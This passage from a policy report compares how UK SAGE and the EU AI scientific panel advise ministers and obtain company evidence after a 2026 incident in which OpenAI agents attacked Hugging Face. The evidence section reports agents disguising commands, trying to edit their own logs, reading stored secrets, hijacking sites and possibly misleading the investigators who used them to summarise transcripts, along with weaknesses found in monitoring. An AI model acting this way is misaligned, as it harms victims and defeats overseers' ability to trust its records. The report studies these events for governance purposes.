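The AI Office sets many of the panel's tasks, helps run its secretariat, receives the results and may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence. Each power is reasonable by itself, but the combination becomes awkward if the panel finds fault with the AI Office, for instance by concluding that the Office should have evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

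Commission officials then brief Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and can shorten or soften the panel's advice. The panel's chair has no right to meet her or to correct the briefing. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, which would expose a misleading summary, but it can withhold material that involves business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". Advice about an American company during a trade dispute could fall under that exception.

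| Step | SAGE | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | Officials working for COBR | The AI Office, or members on their own initiative |
| Choosing the experts | The chief scientific adviser | The Commission, after consulting the chair |
| Writing the advice | The secretariat; the chairs approve the minutes | Usually a rapporteur with two contributors |
| Taking it to politicians | The chief scientific adviser, in person | AI Office officials |
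| Likeliest cause of delay | A vague question, or too many at once | Procedure, or slow handling by the AI Office |
| Easiest place to reword | The minutes and the adviser's spoken summary | Officials' briefings for the commissioner |

Ministers can miss scientific advice when it has to pass through one office, as happened in Northern Ireland during the pandemic. The chief medical officer was also a senior manager in the health department, and scientific advice reached the other ministers only through that department. The other ministers did not receive the minutes of the local scientific group. Hallett recommended an independent chief medical officer with no managerial role in the department, though she found no evidence that the politicians had asked for the papers. By the same reasoning, the Joint Research Centre should run the EU panel's secretariat alone.

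### What advisers gain by being in the room

Vallance told the inquiry that sitting in meetings with ministers gave him and Whitty a sense of which policies ministers were considering and what evidence would help. They could also correct mistakes immediately, which advisers cannot do through a written opinion alone. This mattered because ministers struggled with some of the science. Vallance's notes record that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, found the difference between relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. A minister dealing with an AI incident would have similar trouble with the difference between what a model can do in a test and what it is likely to do in use.

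An adviser who attends ministers' meetings can also stop a bad idea early. Ministers wanted to be seen to act on Covid-19, and some were drawn to treatments with little evidence. Vallance and Whitty insisted on proper clinical trials. One of these, RECOVERY, found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients. After an AI incident, ministers might similarly be tempted to announce that all models must pass a safety test that nobody has yet shown to work.

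Wales and Scotland provide evidence of the drawbacks of distance between scientific advisers and ministers. In Wales, the public health agency normally spoke to ministers through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, told the inquiry he could not rule out that hearing from the agency directly would have changed what ministers did in early 2020. His Scottish counterpart, Nicola Sturgeon, could not question SAGE's scientists, so she had a Scottish advisory group set up under an academic chair. But Scotland's chief medical officer, the group's link to ministers, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020, and the group often struggled to get direct access to ministers.

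### Guessing what ministers will accept

The usual worry is that advisers who are close to ministers start to offer only what ministers will accept. The clearest admission of this came from John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, who told the inquiry that his group was slow to model a lockdown in detail because its members were unsure whether such a radical measure was politically acceptable.

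Vallance denied that SAGE had given only palatable advice, although he added that it would not have given advice that was "totally impractical". He said that from February 2020 it had advised on measures that together amounted to a lockdown, and that it gave ministers unwelcome warnings that autumn. Both men may be right, because SAGE could have discussed the individual measures while its modellers spent too little time on a full lockdown.

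Edmunds worked in a sub-group that had little contact with ministers, so his experience is poor evidence against close ties to them. He was guessing at the politics because nobody had told him what the government was trying to achieve. Hallett drew the same conclusion and recommended that advisers have a better understanding of governments' objectives. From December 2020 the head of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 taskforce attended SAGE, which helped its members understand what policies were conceivable. But experts who know that ministers have ruled something out may stop studying it. In an AI incident, ministers should explain their aims and ask the experts to assess even the options they have ruled out themselves, including a full halt to testing.

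Advisers also cut material from their own papers for defensible reasons. In April 2021 SAGE's behavioural group brought a draft paper that included policy proposals, and the final version left them out. Vallance thought this was right because proposing policies was not SAGE's role, but he also remarked that papers containing such proposals were often less well received. An observer cannot easily tell whether the proposals were removed on principle or to help the paper's reception.

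This worry became public in April 2020, when BBC's *Coronavirus* reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The Guardian had already named him and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with him on the campaign to leave the EU, as attendees. Downing Street denied that Cummings was a member. Critics feared that scientists would speak less freely in front of him.

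Later evidence does not show that Cummings softened the advice. By mid-March he was pressing for tougher restrictions, and Vallance considered him one of the best at challenging what the scientists told ministers. But SAGE's membership was secret at the time, so the public had no way to judge his influence, and another political adviser might have pushed the other way. AI raises a further concern, because the conflict-of-interest rules for experts do not cover political advisers, and one who had come from an AI company could hear every doubt about its model. Instead of attending, political advisers could put their questions to the chief scientific adviser after the meeting.

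### Half-price meals in August 2020

The Eat Out to Help Out scheme suggests that an adviser close to the prime minister may not hear about every relevant policy. In August 2020 the British government paid half the cost of restaurant meals from Monday to Wednesday, up to £10 a person. The Treasury had designed the scheme with the tax authority in May and June, and Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, announced it on 8 July. According to the BBC, the Covid inquiry concluded that the scheme was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice".

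Neither Vallance nor SAGE received a formal request for advice before the scheme began, and the scheme is not named in SAGE's minutes. Vallance told the inquiry that the scheme would inevitably increase infections because it brought people from different households together, often indoors. He could not say by how much, because the government was lifting other restrictions at the same time. The economist Thiemo Fetzer estimated that the scheme accounted for 8 to 17 per cent of new infection clusters while it ran.

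The Treasury's defence is that restaurants had to follow safety measures which, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026), the government had designed with health and scientific experts. Sunak also argued that scientists had almost a month to object between the announcement and the launch. That is a fair criticism of the advisers. Vallance wrote that he and his colleagues tried to give advice wherever they saw policy being developed, and after 8 July they could have put a sentence about restaurants in the minutes without being asked.

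It does not excuse the Treasury. One of its senior economists had listened to SAGE meetings regularly since March, while the scientists had nobody in the Treasury's meetings. The scientists' closeness to Johnson did not help, because another department was making the policy. After an AI incident, a business department might promise a company that its model could stay on sale in return for investment, and the science adviser might learn of the promise from the news.

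Advisers also disliked the secrecy of economic advice. Vallance was among those who suggested an independent economic group to work alongside SAGE, and he understood that the Treasury did not want one. In a September 2020 briefing, the Treasury called a short lockdown "catastrophic" but did not assess the economic cost of not imposing one. Ministers considering whether to pause a widely used AI model would probably hear similar warnings from the Treasury, and scientists would have no way to check them.

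### The dismissal of David Nutt

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had features that many reformers want, including an outside chair and a minister who had to consult it. In January 2009 its chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him. The government had already rejected the council's advice on cannabis, and soon rejected its advice on ecstasy too.

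In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than ecstasy, LSD or cannabis, and accused Smith of distorting the evidence. The next day her successor, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign, saying that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt replied that he had been speaking as an academic about his own field. Within two weeks, five other members had resigned.

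Johnson had a reasonable point about campaigning, but a ban on criticism would have left the public with only the minister's version of a disagreement about evidence. In March 2010 the government published principles that settled much of the dispute. Under them, advisers may speak publicly about their advice and research, even when these conflict with policy, if they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Advisers should accept that ministers may decide on other grounds.

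The principles did not remove political pressure. That same month, under strong pressure from the press, the council recommended a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that newspapers had linked to several deaths, and Johnson announced the ban the same day. Another member, Eric Carlin, resigned because he thought the decision was based too much on media and political pressure. The laughing gas dispute of 2023 went better because ministers explained their reasons and nobody lost their post.

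Nutt's distance from the government therefore gave him less protection than Vallance had as a civil servant. An outside chair can be easier to remove, because he has no employment rights and ministers can manage without him. But civil servants must accept limits on what they say publicly. According to The Independent, Vallance wrote in May 2020 that Downing Street was trying to "strong arm" him and Whitty into appearing beside Johnson after Cummings had explained a lockdown journey that Vallance thought broke the rules. He and other scientists also received abuse and threats over a policy they did not control, and at times he wondered whether he should continue.

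Members of the EU panel have a better defence than Nutt had, because a lecture based on published research should not breach their conditions on independence or confidentiality. But the British rule that ministers should meet the chair before rejecting advice would be worth copying.

### Independent SAGE

Scientists who distrust the official advisory body can set up their own. In spring 2020 David King, the former chief adviser who had organised the foot-and-mouth science group in 2001, founded Independent SAGE, which published its advice and held its discussions online. Susan Michie, a psychologist who sat on both Independent SAGE and SAGE's behavioural sub-group, told the inquiry that the main reason for founding it was the secrecy around SAGE's members, minutes and reports.

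Independent SAGE's influence is hard to measure. The group first met on 4 May 2020, the day the government released the names of SAGE's participants, and the minutes followed on 29 May. But Vallance was also pressing for openness from inside, and some papers had appeared in March, so Independent SAGE probably added to the pressure for openness but was not its only source. It had less effect on policy, since the government never adopted its aim of driving infections close to zero. Its name was also a drawback, because it implied that SAGE's scientists were not independent.

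The prime minister could also consult SAGE's critics directly. On 20 September 2020 Johnson met scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach, along with Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE presented a shortlist of measures that included a short lockdown, but Johnson did not order a lockdown until the end of October. Leaders who choose which dissenters to hear can use them to test official advice, but can also use them to justify delay.

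An independent group would have more difficulty with AI than with Covid-19, because its members could question the official panel's reasoning but would seldom see the company's logs. The group would be most useful before and after an incident, when much of the argument is about published research.

### What the Commission has done with its panel's advice

There is little evidence on whether the EU acts on the panel's advice, because the panel is new. Its clearest influence has been on the November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office dropped the panel's difficult suggestions because they cannot compare them with the final list.

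Virkkunen has paid attention to the panel, calling the October meeting although no rule required it. But the reasons she gave in Lisbon for the November questions do not show what the panel recommended or whether she agreed with it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's appearance before the AI Board in November gave the panel a useful second route to decision-makers, because officials from 27 countries heard his views directly rather than through an AI Office summary. The Board may invite experts case by case, so he has no right to return.

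Judging fairly whether the panel's advice influenced a decision would require comparing the advice, the AI Office's response and the eventual decision. The Commission could publish all three for the November questions once the companies have answered. Until then, supporters can show that the panel was involved, but not that it changed a decision.

### Who would tell the president of the United States

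The chief scientific adviser in the United States is the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who under a 1976 law advises the president and works in the president's executive office. Outside experts can reach the president through a council on science and technology that the director co-chairs. The government's AI testing centre has less direct access because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its findings would normally pass through that agency and the commerce secretary before reaching the White House.

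In October 2026 President Trump added another route to the White House. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reported that he had put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who used to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. As director of national intelligence he is by law the president's principal adviser on intelligence, and he has regular access to the president, which the testing centre lacks. After an attack by AI agents, he would probably tell the president what had happened.

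Under this arrangement, Clayton would not have to wait for an appointment, and American intelligence agencies have rules requiring analysts to state how confident they are and to consider other explanations, which SAGE did only occasionally in its 2020 minutes. But Clayton would have to explain other people's science, and if the force also recommends policy, he would combine evidence and political advice in one briefing. The testing centre could help by sending a technical expert to brief the president with him.

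An adviser's formal title may matter less than whether the president wants to hear from them. In August 2020 Trump brought Scott Atlas, a radiologist sceptical of lockdowns, into the White House as a Covid-19 adviser. Deborah Birx, who co-ordinated the official response, later said she had seen the president present graphs she had not made, and concluded that someone was giving him a parallel set of data. An AI company's chief executive can reach Trump by phone, so a scientific adviser would need to know what the executive had told him.

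### Seats, access, replies and chairs

The most useful of the common proposals is to guarantee advisers a seat, provided that the guarantee covers the meeting where the decision is made. Vallance had a seat in COBR but not in the Treasury's discussions about restaurants. For AI, the right to attend should apply to any ministerial meeting that decides whether a model may stay in use, whichever department calls it. In the EU, giving the panel's chair a standing invitation to AI Board meetings would require almost no resources.

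Direct access to the head of government lets advisers get round a department that withholds bad news, which is why the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was worth writing. Routine access has drawbacks, because a prime minister has little time, may favour an adviser who agrees with him and, if several scientists can ring him, will have to choose between them. Direct access works better as a reserve right. The chair could write to the prime minister, or in the EU to the Commission's president, if a minister had rejected advice on an urgent danger or had not replied by an agreed deadline.

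If ministers had replied in writing to every piece of advice, SAGE's members would have had to guess much less about how it was used. Vallance admitted that he and Whitty could have given the sub-groups more feedback. But SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and drafting a reply each time would have left officials less time for the emergency. Ministers would probably have signed standard letters. It would be enough to require a reply when a minister makes a decision on which the panel has advised. The reply should state which findings the minister accepted, which other considerations prevailed and where the economic estimates came from. It can be a paragraph on the day, with a fuller account later.

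Appointing an independent chair with an official as deputy is meant to combine the freedom of the EU's design with the access of Britain's. The chair would approve the wording of the advice and could explain it publicly. The official would take it into government and report back on upcoming decisions. Scotland's group came closest to this arrangement, but its main weakness was that the official seldom attended. If the deputy does attend, ministers may find it easier to deal with a colleague and stop inviting the chair. The chair should therefore see the deputy's briefing before it goes to ministers, and both should attend when ministers discuss it.

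Appointing an outside chair would be a bigger change for SAGE than it appears, because the chief scientific adviser's authority with ministers comes partly from chairing the group. Britain could try it first for AI, where ministers may have to judge a company they are also trying to attract. The EU already has an outside chair, but it lacks an official with the right to attend when the AI Office briefs Virkkunen on the panel's advice. The Joint Research Centre could provide one.

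## Getting evidence from the companies involved

Scientific advisers with access to ministers also need evidence, and after an AI incident the company whose model was involved holds most of it. Outsiders see that evidence only if the law compels the company to share it, the company invites them in, or it chooses to report what it knows.

### The evidence and its holders

A week after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face, METR said outside investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder. They should also be able to read complete transcripts (the records of what each agent reasoned and did), interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take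 weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

METR wrote its list for people who want to know why agents misbehave. Ministers also need to know who is still exposed, so an advisory panel needs records from victims and suppliers as well.

| Evidence | Use to a panel | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, with their reasoning | What the agents did and what they were after | The company that ran them |
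| Server and network logs | Which systems they reached, and whether they have left | The company, the victims, and any cloud or software supplier in between |
| The model | Whether the behaviour recurs, with and without safeguards | The company; outsiders can test only a version on sale |
| Results of earlier tests | Whether anyone had seen warning signs | The company; sometimes UK AISI or METR |
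| Training records | Why it happened, and whether other models share the fault | The company alone |
| Records of earlier incidents | Whether the event is part of a pattern | The company; METR has some |

A panel should collect the victims' logs even when the company co-operates fully, because agents can falsify the company's records. Wijk and colleagues found that in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had disguised the command it was running as a different one. These cases were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit their past logs, but the investigators found no successful change to the underlying records. A victim's logs may also be unreliable, since these agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers, but faking both sets consistently would be much harder.

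A panel can gather some of this evidence before anything goes wrong. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, also includes a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. Advisers who had read both would have had a baseline for their first questions in July.

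### The EU panel's request for assistance

The EU panel has to go through the European Commission to get documents from a company, using a "request for assistance" under the Commission's 2025 regulation. No such request has become public.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a rapporteur for the task | The Commission or the panel's secretariat | Without a rapporteur there can be no request |
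| Authorise the rapporteur to ask | At least a third of the panel, 20 of 60 | Too few members agree, or too few answer |
| Submit a reasoned request | The rapporteur | The AI Office asks for more, and the request is incomplete until the answer arrives |
| Judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, within two weeks of a complete request | The AI Office | Refusal, with reasons |
| Send a formal request to the provider | The Commission | It may decide not to, and it has no deadline |
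| Answer | The provider | A late or incomplete reply, at the risk of a fine |
| Open the documents to the rapporteur and contributors, for a limited time | The AI Office | Refusal on grounds of data security or confidentiality |

The threshold of 20 members is sensible because an alert needs 31, so a worried minority can look for evidence before it tries to persuade the majority. The need for a rapporteur is more of a problem when members start an alert on their own initiative. One article of the regulation has the Commission appoint rapporteurs and another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, but neither specifies how those members would get one. The panel should settle this in its rules of procedure before the next incident.

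A request is most likely to fail on the test of necessity and proportionality. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task, and that the amount, scope, detail and type of material requested go no further than the task needs. That is difficult without knowing what the company has. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account by the IT company noze, reports that Cotra, one of the August investigators, later wrote that the agents had used four message boards inside OpenAI, not one. In August, a rapporteur who asked for "the message board" might have missed the other three, and a request for every communication between agents might have been too broad. The AI Office could reduce the problem by accepting an initial request for an inventory of the records, which would reveal few trade secrets.

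The route is also slow. A complete request sent on 3 August 2026, the day after the AI Office gained its powers, would have brought a decision by 17 August. The Commission would then have had to issue its own request and give OpenAI time to reply, so the rapporteur would probably have seen nothing before 26 August, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The advantage over a voluntary arrangement is that a provider that ignores the Commission's request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

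Only the rapporteur and contributors, normally three people, may read what the company sends. This protects trade secrets, but an alert needs the votes of at least 28 members, most of whom will not have read the documents. Those members need at least a summary, which the rapporteur could write and the AI Office could check for confidential details.

The regulation gives the panel access only to documents that follow a request for assistance. The panel helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but these were the Office's own requests, so the panel has no clear right to read the answers. For the panel to test a model, the Commission has to open an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to the model.

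### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood obtained access by agreement with OpenAI, which let in three investigators while its own inquiry was still open. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the messages and files on the main board, and they spoke with staff. OpenAI also paid for the computing, which METR estimated at about $400,000 at list prices. That figure comes from a reader's notes on the full report, posted under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Other readers there quoted the report as saying that OpenAI had planned for two days on site and invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate.

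OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, which according to noze ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the internal store of software packages that the agents used as a message board. The investigators' terms did not let them check whether that was the first time. The worst day inside OpenAI's own network, 19 July, fell outside the period. Agents read 956 stored secrets that day, such as passwords and keys, and took over part of the system that was running the tests. The public has only OpenAI's account of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

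The agreement also excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned remedies would help. For a minister, the first question mattered most, because the case for leaving GPT-5.6 Sol on sale rested on the safeguards. In October, three months after ministers would have wanted the information, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents.

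The investigators could not run the prototype either, although they estimated that it produced nearly all of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 5 per cent. They had the prototype's transcripts but could not test what it would do if they changed the task or the instructions. METR had asked for this kind of testing in July.

They did not have time to read such long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. They warned in their report that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them or misled them. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A panel would have as much text to read. It could use a model from another company or an openly available one, and have people read a random sample to measure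 how often the summaries are wrong.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They opened it by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Any panel that works under similar terms should publish such a statement, so that readers know whether the redactions matter without seeing the redacted information.

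The investigators' main finding, on why the agents attacked, contradicted what OpenAI had told the public in July. A LessWrong reader therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent. The reader's reasons were that OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. But OpenAI's terms did determine which questions the investigators could answer, and a government that relied on their report would have had the same gaps in its evidence.

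Anthropic offered better terms in the autumn. It agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's own models for eight weeks, or longer if both sides consent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, contains no report on those incidents.

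CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic went further on 15 October, giving six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They may publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of detail. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what sort of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. However, no law prevents Anthropic from sending METR's staff away, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

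### When the company decides what to report

Governments usually hear of an AI incident from the company, as the Commission did from OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice, which both companies have signed, adds time limits. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved.

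A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how much depends on that starting point. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, more than half of the delay came before it knew. With a five-day limit, the government would have heard by early September at the latest, and perhaps in early August, but no reporting deadline could have made OpenAI report the incident before it knew. In June and July, the government had no reason to preserve its logs unless its own security staff had noticed the agent, and many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months.

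Companies can also miss incidents even when they are looking for them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions before it disclosed its three break-ins in July, but in August it found a set of sessions it had overlooked, which included a fourth incident from January. A separate problem is that companies can choose what to disclose. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

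Victims sometimes learn of an incident before the AI provider does, as Hugging Face did. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, companies in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These notices go to national cybersecurity authorities, which have no particular reason to pass them to the AI Office. A simple rule requiring them to forward any notice in which the attacker appears to be an AI agent would give the EU panel a source that does not depend on the provider.

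### How much ash an engine can take

In April 2010 ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of northern Europe's airspace for about six days. International guidance was to avoid ash altogether. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet had lost all four engines after flying into ash near Java. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, could forecast where the ash would go, but nobody in government could say what concentration of ash was safe to fly through, because that depended on the engines and their makers held the data.

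Airlines flew test flights, and on 20 April the UK's Civil Aviation Authority reopened UK airspace after the manufacturers agreed that their engines could tolerate low concentrations of ash. The limit was 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Four weeks later the authority allowed flights at up to 4 milligrams for a limited time, if the airline had its manufacturers' agreement. Few tests had used such low concentrations, so both limits rested on engineering judgement as well as data. In 2016 engineers at Rolls-Royce re-examined the limits and argued for counting the total dose, so that two hours at 2 milligrams would count the same as one hour at 4.

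SAGE worked on that emergency too, and UK government guidance records that it produced scenarios of how events might develop. Its scientists could advise on the volcano, but the figure that allowed flights to resume had to come from industry. AI developers hold similar knowledge. An outside panel can describe what the agents did, but the company is best placed to judge which safeguards would hold and for how long.

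AI companies have less incentive to supply evidence quickly than the aviation industry had in 2010. Airspace stayed closed by default then, which cost the airlines a great deal every day, so the industry had a strong reason to produce its data quickly. Engine makers also had a reason to be cautious, because they would have shared the blame for a crash. After an AI incident, the model stays on sale by default, so the company loses nothing by answering slowly. The same company also judges whether the model is safe and profits from selling it. Ministers could change these incentives by announcing a short restriction that ends once the company has supplied specified evidence and the panel has checked it. The restriction would have to be narrow, perhaps a halt to one kind of test, because mistakenly shutting down a widely used model could do more harm than the incident.

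The ash limit also shows how to record a company's judgement when there is little evidence. Advisers should attribute the figure to the company, describe what it is based on, and set a date to review it.

### Security clearance

Some evidence is secret for national security reasons. A software flaw that AI agents have discovered is useful to any attacker until the vendor fixes it, and an intelligence agency may know whether a foreign government is copying the method.

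Under the British guidance, the Government Office for Science may have to set up and chair a separate SAGE subgroup of security-cleared people. It does not publish the subgroup's outcome. A cell within COBR gives intelligence only to cleared participants, who agree with the cell what they can pass on to the rest of SAGE for use in its advice. Under the guidance, planners should include at least some participants with Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material, and consider secure communication links.

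Planners would have to set up a cleared subgroup of SAGE well before an AI incident, because Developed Vetting takes months. It also normally requires about ten years' residence in the UK, which rules out many of the AI researchers who have moved there recently. A subgroup formed at short notice would probably consist of officials from UK AISI and the intelligence agencies, with hardly anyone from outside government to question them. The Government Office for Science could start vetting perhaps a dozen university scientists now. The subgroup should tell the rest of SAGE how confident it is and what kind of evidence it relied on, since the others cannot check its conclusion.

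The EU has rules on secrecy but no equivalent subgroup. Panel members must follow the Commission's rules on classified information, which require a security clearance for anything above the lowest grade. Members from outside the EU, including some of the panel's best-known experts, would find it hard to get one. The Commission may consider security when choosing a rapporteur, so nationality could matter more than expertise in a sensitive case.

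Clearance covers only the state's own secrets. A British scientist with Developed Vetting has no more right than anyone else to read OpenAI's transcripts.

### Emergency powers to demand information

Britain has no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand documents from AI providers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, has proposed emergency powers that would let the government obtain information from AI companies during an incident. In 2024 it had already called for a national system for reporting AI incidents.

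The United States has a similar gap. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say several state attorneys general have shown interest in the Hugging Face attack but no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and work with groups such as METR.

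The British government already has emergency powers under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to, for example, human welfare or the environment, and existing law may not be enough. No government has used these powers, even for Covid-19. The attack on Hugging Face would hardly have met that test in July, and ministers would have needed information from the companies to find out how serious it was. A power to ask questions should therefore have a much lower threshold than a power to restrict a model. It could begin with a duty to preserve records as soon as the government gives notice. Without that duty, a routine repair can destroy evidence, as happened to the agents' first message board.

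Companies will object that a power to demand evidence exposes trade secrets. The objection is strong for training data and model design, but weak for a list of the outside systems an agent entered, which would teach a competitor little. Most of what advisers need in the first days is information like that list. Anthropic's October terms suggest that companies can accept much deeper access if they trust the people involved. But Anthropic chose METR, and it would not choose the members of a government panel, who could join a competitor when their term ended. A duty of confidentiality with real penalties would partly address this concern, as would leaving design documents out of the first request.

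The security objection is more serious, because every copy of the evidence is another target. The July transcripts contain working methods for breaking into other companies' systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. University scientists with the files on their laptops would be easier to attack. Advisers could instead read the material on isolated machines, either at the regulator or at the company. Reading it at the company is quicker but lets the company choose the files, as OpenAI did in August. In that case, the law should require the company to list what it has withheld and why.

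Another objection is that staff will be less open if their answers can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Air accident investigation offers a partial solution. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence, but American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. The Board invites manufacturers' engineers to help establish the facts but excludes them from the analysis. An AI law could copy both rules, provided the regulator gathered its own evidence for any penalty.

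A British power to demand evidence would also have limited reach. OpenAI has an office in London, but the prototype and its records are in the United States, and the company could claim that American law or export controls forbid it to hand them over. Britain could threaten fines or restrict sales, as the EU can, but the threat would be weaker because its market is smaller. Smaller countries would gain more from an agreement under which the Commission or an American agency shares what it obtains. The EU panel's rules don't provide for such sharing, since they limit access to the rapporteur and contributors.

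## Publishing advice and speaking to the public

Advisers who have read a company's records know things the public does not. Somebody has to publish and explain their advice, and somebody should check what ministers say about it. These are three separate duties, though governments tend to call them all "communication". An advisory body can do one well while nobody does the others.

### Who holds each duty

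| | SAGE | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the advice | The secretariat, with the Cabinet Office and Downing Street involved in the timing | The secretariat, "without undue delay" |
| Explaining it to the public | Usually the chief scientific adviser, in line with the ministers' communications strategy | Nobody in particular |
| Advising on official messages | SAGE, if asked; government communications staff write the messages | Nobody in particular |
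| What members may say in their own name | Anything outside SAGE's business, but they should avoid public positions on policy | Anything that is not confidential |

The UK government's SAGE guidance makes the secretariat responsible for publishing papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", in accordance with the Freedom of Information Act. The secretariat may remove material to protect national security, personal information or policy that ministers are still working on, and a security-cleared subgroup's conclusions stay secret. *The Government's Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021) stated that the Cabinet Office and Downing Street would have to agree to the timing of SAGE's releases in future emergencies. The government also refused MPs' request to publish what the chief scientific adviser and chief medical officer had told COBR and the prime minister. COBR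 is formally a committee of the cabinet, and governments do not normally disclose cabinet discussions. The public can therefore read SAGE's published conclusions but not how its chair described them to ministers.

The EU panel's publication rules are firmer on paper. The European Commission's 2025 regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations without undue delay, with exceptions for business secrets and the Union's strategic interests. But it sets no specific deadline and does not mention publishing qualified alerts. An alert is arguably an opinion, since warning the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under the AI Act, but the AI Office could equally treat it as a confidential step in an investigation. The panel should settle this with the secretariat before it sends its first alert.

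The two systems differ more in what members may say. The SAGE secretariat tells participants to keep the content of meetings confidential and not to appear to speak for the group, but those from outside government may speak freely on other matters. The request to avoid public positions on policy would be awkward for AI researchers, many of whom have already called for or against regulation. Bengio, for example, signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. The EU rules contain no such request. But if a panel member called in a newspaper for a model to be taken off the market and then drafted an alert about it, the model's provider would certainly quote the article. Members working on a particular case would be wiser to say nothing about the remedy until the panel has finished. A rule that silenced all 60 members would repeat the dispute over David Nutt's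 dismissal.

Advising on official messages gets the least attention. The British guidance suggests that SAGE could write a briefing pack or a list of common questions and answers, add a communications expert, or lend one of its scientists to COBR's communications staff. In February 2020 the government revived a group from the 2009 flu pandemic that had advised on behaviour and communications, but dropped "communications" from its name and remit because it regarded messages as its own business. Hallett thought this confused writing messages, which is a job for government, with research on how people will understand them, which is a job for scientists. She found that it led to a fragmented approach and to tension between the scientists and the government's own behavioural teams.

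### SAGE's papers in the pandemic

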